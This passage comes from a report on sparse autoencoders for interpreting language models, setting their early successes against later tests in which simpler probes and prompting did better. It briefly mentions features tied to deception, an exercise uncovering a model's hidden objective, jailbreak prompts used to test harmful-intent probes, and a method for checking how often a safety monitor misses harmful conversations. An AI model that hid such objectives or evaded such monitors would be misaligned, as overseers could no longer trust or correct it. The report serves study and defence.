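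Anthropic's researchers first tried to train models in which each neuron had one meaning. They gave up, partly because of a calculation about a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four equally common contexts are each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only in the first context, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers then turned to a post hoc method.

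### The algorithm

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns a token's activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f. The decoder then uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The d's are the learned directions, or features, and W, b and c are also learned. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large number of tokens:

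‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with enough features could copy its input. The directions also need a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty tiny by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

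Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, and that a sparse autoencoder has learned the right directions:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) |
| Web requests | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Citations | (−0.6, −0.8) |

All three concepts change the first neuron's activation, so that neuron alone cannot identify any of them. Let the rows of W be the three directions, and let b and c be zero. A web request of strength 2 produces the activations (−1.2, 1.6), and the encoder computes:

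- Korean text: (−1.2 × 1) + (1.6 × 0) = −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0
- Web requests: (−1.2 × −0.6) + (1.6 × 0.8) = 2
- Citations: (−1.2 × −0.6) + (1.6 × −0.8) = −0.56, which ReLU turns into 0

The decoder multiplies the second direction by 2 and recovers the activations exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Suppose that Korean text and a web request occur together, each with strength 1. The activations are (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder gives both concepts a strength of 0.4. These are the right two concepts, but their strengths are too low, and the squared error is about 0.29. Superposition causes this interference when concepts are not rare enough.

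The penalty also makes training push strengths below their true values. In the first case, lowering the web request's strength from 2 to 1.95 would cut the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token, an idea from 2013. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used a variant that sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero.

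### How a learned feature gets its label

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name one, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so the label fits strong activations much better than weak ones. The feature was also inactive on some Arabic text, including several uses of the prefix "al-", where a different feature was active.

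Nobody can read examples for millions of features, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out, so language models write most of the labels. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description.
2. Using that description, the language model predicts how active the feature will be on other passages.
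3. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations becomes the label's score.

They published the results for the first five features in one layer, without selecting the best:

| Label written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
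| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The label "Legal terms and court case references" predicts the feature's activity poorly, even though it sounds like a clear concept. Someone who browses labels without the scores would not know which to trust.

A high score can mislead too. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" would score well even though the feature is inactive on many other phrases the label covers. Such scores may not even distinguish a trained model from a random one, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar comparison by eye in 2023. When they shuffled their model's weights, they found many single-token features and could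 make little sense of the rest.

Researchers can also test a label by changing the feature and watching what the model writes. This is stronger evidence because the autoencoder's training uses only the model's activations, not its later output. If turning up the "Arabic" feature makes the model write Arabic, the feature affects the model's behaviour as the label suggests.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

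Cunningham and colleagues worked independently of the Anthropic team, and the two groups published within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Both were responding to an earlier Anthropic paper on superposition. Anthropic's test model had one layer of 512 neurons, which the team broke down into 4,096 features. A member of the team rated how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, without knowing which was which. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater could not guess at a meaning. The median score was 12 for samples from features and 0 for neurons.

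It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to customers. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% of them never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to bugs in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up made Claude produce a false error message for working code. Turning it far down made Claude predict the output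 broken code would have given without the bug.

The team also found features related to deception, power-seeking and bias, but warned readers not to conclude much from their existence. A model needs some way to represent lying in order to understand a novel, so a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many of the features were hard to interpret and that a full map of such a model might require billions or trillions of features.

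### Free weights and ready-made tools

These projects were too expensive for most university groups to repeat, and outsiders could not inspect Claude or GPT-4. Google DeepMind removed much of these obstacles in the summer of 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its openly available Gemma 2 models. To build them, Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored roughly 22 million gigabytes of activations. They released the results under a licence that lets anyone use them for free.

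A researcher can load one of these autoencoders in a few lines of code with SAELens, a free software library. The first example in its documentation loads one for the smallest Gemma 2 model. As with SHAP, a user who copies the example also copies its settings, which here are a middle layer, about 16,000 features and a particular level of sparsity. For that layer, Google DeepMind released autoencoders in seven sizes, the largest with about a million features, and at several levels of sparsity. Size affects what a researcher will find. In Anthropic's small model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a code that writes files as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, one of which responded mainly to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

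People who don't want to write code can use Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, their labels and the texts that activate them. It began as a project in which volunteers labelled neurons, and its developers shifted its focus to sparse autoencoders in 2024 (*Announcing Neuronpedia*). Lin (2025) released the site's code and four terabytes of data in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. According to its documentation, Neuronpedia requires no setup or specialised hardware.

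Companies have continued to release autoencoders. Goodfire gave away some that also power its commercial product, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every size of the newer Gemma 3 models and requires about five times as much storage as the first release. Researchers soon used it, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

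Release dates show what was available but not how many people used it. The survey of conference papers described earlier does not show this either, because it counted sparse autoencoders together with other concept-based methods.

### What made the method easy to adopt

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled data. A team can train one on any large collection of text and look through the features afterwards, whereas training a classifier to detect deception requires first collecting and labelling examples of deceptive and honest text. With millions of features to search, the team is likely to find some that make memorable examples. A chatbot that says it is a bridge is easier to understand than a small improvement on a benchmark.

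The method also gave researchers numbers to improve. They could compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity and publish new variants that did better. But the developers doubted that these proxy metrics measured what mattered. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide but called it imperfect. Lieberum and colleagues reported that the field had no agreed measure of quality. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own direction, and so achieve perfect reconstruction with meaningless features.

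Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder shows how much the choice of metric matters. They replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse its predictions became. A common way to report this is to compare the loss in accuracy with the loss caused by setting the same activations to zero, and by that measure the autoencoder scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activations ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that predicts as well as the altered GPT-4, which was about 10% of what GPT-4 had used. Karvonen and colleagues later concluded that most research on sparse autoencoders had measured progress with proxies whose practical relevance was unclear.

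The laboratories' reputation probably helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of their free tools. Both appear in Nous Research's *SAELens*, an optional set of instructions for an AI agent, which explains how to use the library of the same name and describes the technique as based on "Anthropic's groundbreaking research".

LIME and SHAP also spread through convenient software, an appealing theory and well-known examples, perhaps with help from official guidance. Sparse autoencoders spread without such guidance, so a method evidently does not need official backing to become popular.

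The spread of sparse autoencoders also differs from the cascade among banks, in which each bank saw what the others had chosen but not why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their methods, results and doubts, so later users could examine the evidence. But that evidence was weak because it consisted largely of proxy metrics and examples.

### Casper's criticism

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, with a probability for each. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, Casper judged in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it had achieved the first three. The other seven included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods could.

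Casper thought the paper relied on "streetlight demos", cases chosen because they were easy to show. The Anthropic team searched for interesting features and then showed what they did, whereas an engineer usually starts with a fault to fix. Casper wanted researchers to choose changes to a model's behaviour in advance, try to make them with sparse autoencoders, and compare the results with those of existing techniques such as further training. He also worried that Anthropic's publicity oversold the work, and wondered whether its research agenda served the company's image more than safety.

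The paper scored −0.74 under his own scoring rule, and he described this result as falling short of expectations. A prediction with probability p scores 1 − p if it comes true and −p if it does not, so the total is the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of all the probabilities. Three came true and he had expected about 3.7, so the shortfall was less than one prediction. The stronger part of his case is the list of tests that nobody had run.

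Readers who replied were divided. One agreed that the paper had almost no comparisons with other methods, and noticed that some passages about dangerous AI barely activated the feature for that concept, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to use the feature as an alarm. Others answered that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, and that only a company like Anthropic could run that experiment. They also objected that Casper blamed Anthropic's publicity when a venture capital firm falsely told governments that interpretability had been solved. Casper called their points about the publicity "basically fair".

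The charge of cherry-picking is only partly right. Templeton and colleagues chose which features to showcase, and said so, but they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret. This comparison doesn't address Casper's main complaint, because engineers who didn't use a sparse autoencoder would seldom read single neurons instead.

Casper did not think that research on sparse autoencoders was misguided. He had listed six possible uses for them, and he praised other researchers for testing the autoencoders on practical tasks they had not hand-picked.

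### Why the bet was reasonable

In 2023, no method was better than sparse autoencoders for searching a language model for concepts that nobody had thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can find only what its user already suspects. Older methods that work without labelled examples, such as principal component analysis, did worse in tests by Cunningham and colleagues. The labels for what these methods found scored lower in the early layers, though the gap had almost closed by the final layer.

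Cunningham and colleagues also gave a model text such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They then changed parts of its activations to match those from a sentence about Vanessa. Changing a few sparse autoencoder features moved the prediction towards "Vanessa" more effectively than changing the same number of principal components. The test had a baseline and a task chosen in advance, although the task was very simple.

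Researchers also reasoned that if superposition is real, a model should contain many more meaningful directions than neurons, and similar directions might appear in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model from a different random start and found another Arabic feature, whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first. Both models had learned from the same text, which could partly explain the match. The team took no position on whether features are real components of a model or just a convenient way to describe it.

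If the theory held, developers might one day detect deception or other dangerous behaviour inside a model without knowing in advance what form it would take. Because the potential benefit was so large and there was no strong alternative, it made sense to fund the research even at modest odds of success. This argument is much weaker for someone who already has labelled examples of the behaviour they want to detect, because they can train a linear probe on those examples and compare it with a sparse autoencoder.

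## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

In early 2025, researchers began publishing the kind of comparison Casper had asked for, testing sparse autoencoders and simpler methods on the same task. The simpler methods were usually better at detecting or producing a concept named in advance. Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding concepts that nobody had named, though fewer studies have compared them with baselines on that task.

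### Detecting a concept in 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, and recorded its activations at the last token. They then trained probes to answer the questions from those activations.

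Five baselines used the activations directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. The sparse autoencoder probe took three steps:

1. Convert the activations into feature strengths, using an autoencoder from Gemma Scope.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples.
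3. Fit a logistic regression to those features.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse autoencoder features to help classifiers when training data were poor. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely than one using every activation to pick up accidental patterns in a small sample.

A researcher who tries many sparse autoencoders and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the team chose methods as a practitioner would, before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with sparse autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of training data, they picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when those probes were excluded.

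They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced data: between 5% and 95% of the examples were "yes".
- Wrong labels: the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Unfamiliar data: in eight datasets, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

Sparse autoencoders did not improve accuracy on average in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", shows why. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5. The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, which nobody could have predicted from its label.

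### How early gains disappeared

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their results differed. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, sparse autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic had instead used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, and when Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share rose to 19.6%.

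That comparison was unfair because the ordinary probe still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, but it took the highest value of each activation dimension across tokens, which works poorly because single dimensions rarely have a clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Against this baseline, the sparse autoencoder's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

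Similarly, when the researchers looked for faults in the data, ordinary logistic regression revealed the same two problems that had at first seemed to favour sparse autoencoders. The first was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, where a feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label in 25% of cases, though the models may have been too strict, since native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check. In the second case, a feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by responding to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop.

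Sparse autoencoders kept some advantages. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Ready-made tools such as Neuronpedia make features quick to inspect, whereas someone using a linear probe has to search for the texts that activate it, but people could build similar tools for probes.

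### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

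The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale as before, and the best single feature did worse. Probes that combined five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

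Further training of the sparse autoencoders on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. Part of the gap came from the reconstruction itself. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

Two aspects of the test put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. First, the linear probe was so accurate that no other method could do noticeably better. Second, the team had used sparse autoencoders to clean the data, which helped the linear probe too. For example, one autoencoder feature showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed such clues, but thought they might eventually have found them by other means.

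Smith and colleagues announced that they would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their reasons included other groups' reports of failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the fact that most successes involved narrow or contrived tasks. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which the method beats baselines. They speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in it, but still recommended it for exploring mysterious failures.

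Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind researchers' reading of the probe results. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on a few clear concepts does not necessarily generalize better than one that uses everything. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing, so its success suggests that interpretability in general is less necessary for this task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the case that sparse autoencoders misdescribe the model, but the linear probe is still the better choice for someone who needs a detector, since it performs better and takes less compute.

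### Steering a model's output

Steering means turning up a feature to change what a model writes, as in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with alternatives on two sizes of Gemma 2. The paper took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's list of labelled features, and used a language model to write examples with and without each concept.

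For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model whose output is only about bridges therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe.

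| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a model further by adjusting a small set of added weights, which takes little computation. Difference in means takes the average activations on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the result as a direction. This method needs labelled examples but almost no computation, and it beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks.

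Prompting has an advantage because companies train chat models to follow instructions. The comparison is still fair for a developer who wants a model to mention baseball, since the developer can just ask. The linear probe was much better than the sparse autoencoder at detection but worse at steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not necessarily make the model write about that concept.

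### Are the labels to blame?

The detection results also point to a fault in the labels. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers picked a feature using examples instead of its Neuronpedia label. The autoencoder often had a suitable feature under a different label. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor results.

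In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better feature labels. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". If a feature was active mainly in posts with a certain tag, they used that tag as its label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum, chose a steering strength for each feature, and repeated the AxBench test. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but prompting still scored higher.

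This is good evidence that the original test underrated sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence that they match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher when they reran it with their own labels, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag, whereas the earlier test covered concepts whether or not a good feature existed. Their method needs labelled text, which removes one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than for products.

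A feature with an accurate label can still work poorly for steering a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with automatic label scores like those described earlier, and usefulness with the AxBench steering score. Kendall's rank correlation between the two measures was 0.298. This is the share of autoencoder pairs that had the same order on both measures minus the share that had opposite orders. The more interpretable autoencoder was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

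Wang and colleagues selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's predictions for the next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero, so a clear label is a poor guide to which feature will steer the model well.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

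A more basic problem is that interpretability scores can fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied the idea behind the 2018 tests of saliency maps. The researchers replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these labels scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

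The researchers suggest that random networks preserve structure already in the text. If a random network gives the word "Tuesday" similar activations each time, a sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for "Tuesday". The label will be correct, but it will describe the text rather than anything the network has learned.

The trained and random models did differ in other ways. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied sets of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while most features in the random models responded to one word or a few, whatever the layer. The gap in scores was also clearer in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier findings in a one-layer model. High scores are therefore compatible with real learning but are not enough to establish it.

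### Good reconstruction with the wrong parts

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from a list they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each set of activations. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and level of sparsity. A true direction counted as recovered if a learned direction closely matched it.

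In the more realistic version, some directions were common and others very rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while TopK, the design OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions.

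One reason is that common concepts account for most of the variance. Suppose a model represents 100 independent concepts with directions at right angles and equal strengths. Ten of them each appear in 10% of texts, and the other 90 each appear in 0.1%. A concept that appears with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, so the common concepts contribute a total of 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 and the rare ones a total of about 0.09. An autoencoder that learns only the ten common concepts explains 91% of the variance but misses 90 of the 100 concepts. Likewise, the designs in the experiment recovered mainly the most common directions.

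An autoencoder can also learn combinations in place of the concepts themselves. Suppose that every text is in French or English and is about law or cooking, and that these four concepts have directions at right angles. An autoencoder with four features has two ways to reconstruct the activations perfectly:

- It can learn the four concepts. A French legal text then activates "French" and "law", each with strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
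- It can learn the four combinations. The same text then activates only "French legal text", with strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Training a sparse autoencoder favours features that combine concepts, such as law and French, because the combinations incur a lower sparsity penalty. An analyst looking for a "law" feature would find two, each tied to a different language, and turning up the French one would also push the model towards writing in French.

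### Comparison with partly random autoencoders

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had been prevented from learning some of their parts. They used three such baselines:

- Random directions: the directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only when each feature responds.
- Random responses: random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts the directions and the thresholds.
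- Nearly random directions: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

The table gives the results for one design, BatchTopK, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Detection means answering a yes-or-no question using only the best feature. Editing means changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language Parisians speak.

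| Version | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random responses | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that, because their baselines match trained autoencoders, good scores on the usual measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

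"Match" is too strong a word for how the baselines compare with fully trained autoencoders. The paper's headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did best on all of them. Across the two language models tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing score also averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. The version with random directions improved on that score by less than a quarter as much as full training did.

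The version with nearly random directions matched full training at editing, but its directions can change more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training can therefore move these features much closer to real concepts, even if it can't make them match exactly.

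The comparison casts more doubt on interpretability scores and single-feature detection, where even heavily restricted versions did nearly as well. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the same three baselines for comparison.

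That advice matters because designers have had little evidence that their improvements help. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better at detection, but the trend was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues considered one of the eight, the Matryoshka design, a promising fix for some known faults, but it was among the three that recovered few true directions in the artificial data. TopK's success on that data did not carry over to real models, where its partly random versions were again competitive.

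### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) accepts most of the negative results but argues that they concern the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the user supplies the concept to detect or steer. The paper argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the user is trying to discover unknown concepts.

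Their main example uses a set of news headlines and the number of readers each one attracted. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted readership, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the other methods tested, which included asking a language model directly and grouping the headlines by topic. People also rated its hypotheses more helpful.

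Another example comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on how a language model writes rhymes. The model had written a line ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". Experiments that changed the features confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

Errors also do less harm in discovery than in detection. A detector fails if it misses a third of harmful requests. If a feature misses a third of the headlines on its topic, a researcher can still label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without using the feature again.

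The distinction fits the published results well, but sparse autoencoders need to be compared with simpler methods even when they are used for discovery. Ordinary logistic regression also led researchers to the full stop that distinguished ChatGPT's writing, a cue they had not known about. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in a game where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective. A researcher on the DeepMind side added that it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations and have no large initial cost. The headline study resolves this for one kind of task. The rhyming example shows that the approach can work but does not compare it with an alternative.

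Some tasks also fall between the two categories. Marks and others had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They knew this but assumed they had no labelled data separating gender from profession, so they could not train an ordinary probe for gender. Instead, they read the labels of the features the classifier used and removed those related to gender. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this example was easier than it had seemed. Removing features could still help where no such shortcut exists.

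### How research priorities have changed

After its March 2025 announcement, the Google DeepMind team planned to compare related models and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It did not abandon sparse autoencoders, and the company released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The team advised others to spend less effort on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding out why sparse autoencoders fail at practical tasks.

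Anthropic's researchers have moved from listing features to tracing how a model uses them. The rhyming study relied on a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which uses the activations at one layer to predict the output of a later one. With transcoders, researchers can follow a chain of features from a prompt to an answer. Few of the tests described here cover transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues say researchers could apply their random baselines to transcoders, but have not done so themselves.

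All of these comparisons used models with nine billion parameters or fewer, mostly because free sparse autoencoders exist for those models. Larger models may represent concepts differently, and the laboratories that own them have published few comparisons with baselines.

Use of SHAP kept growing despite criticism, whereas one of the main developers of sparse autoencoders tested them, published the failures and changed its plans about 18 months after they became popular. That developer's researchers had an advantage over most SHAP users because they could check the answers for tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

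## Choosing a tool when safety depends on the answer

Unlike the Google DeepMind team, a developer searching a new model for unknown faults has no labelled examples to check a tool against. If the search finds nothing, the developer cannot tell from the result whether the model is sound or the tool was unable to find the fault.

Suppose one new model in ten has a serious hidden fault and a tool never raises false alarms. If the tool finds 90% of such faults, a clean result cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If it finds only 5%, a clean result cuts the chance to about 9.5%, which tells the developer almost nothing. A developer who doesn't know the detection rate may be as reassured by the second tool as by the first. In the hidden-cue experiments with images, for example, a developer could have looked at the heat maps, noticed nothing odd and released a model that relied on a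 blurred background.

### Testing the tool before trusting it

A developer can find out what a clean result is worth before relying on one. Take a company that wants to monitor its chatbot for conversations in which it helps someone commit a crime. The company could test a monitoring tool in five steps:

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague, but "the monitor flags at least 80% of these conversations" can be tested.
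2. Name the observation that would refute the claim, such as more than 30 misses in 100 test cases. If the claim were true, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The company should choose the number in advance, because it is tempting to explain misses away afterwards.
3. Plant known faults. Staff can write harmful conversations, mix them into ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor flags.
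4. Compare the tool with the cheapest baseline, such as a keyword search, a linear probe or a language model that simply reads the conversation.
5. Measure errors on unfamiliar cases, such as new jailbreaks, other languages, and harmless conversations that look harmful, like a nurse's questions about overdoses.

Staff need to plant more than one fault to test a tool. At the usual 95% confidence level, a tool that finds the only planted fault could still have a true detection rate as low as 5%. Finding 10 out of 10 puts the rate above 74%, and finding 20 out of 20 puts it above 86%. These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than natural faults. Testing for false alarms takes even larger samples. To show that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless conversations, the company would have to run it on about 3,000 of them without a false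 alarm.

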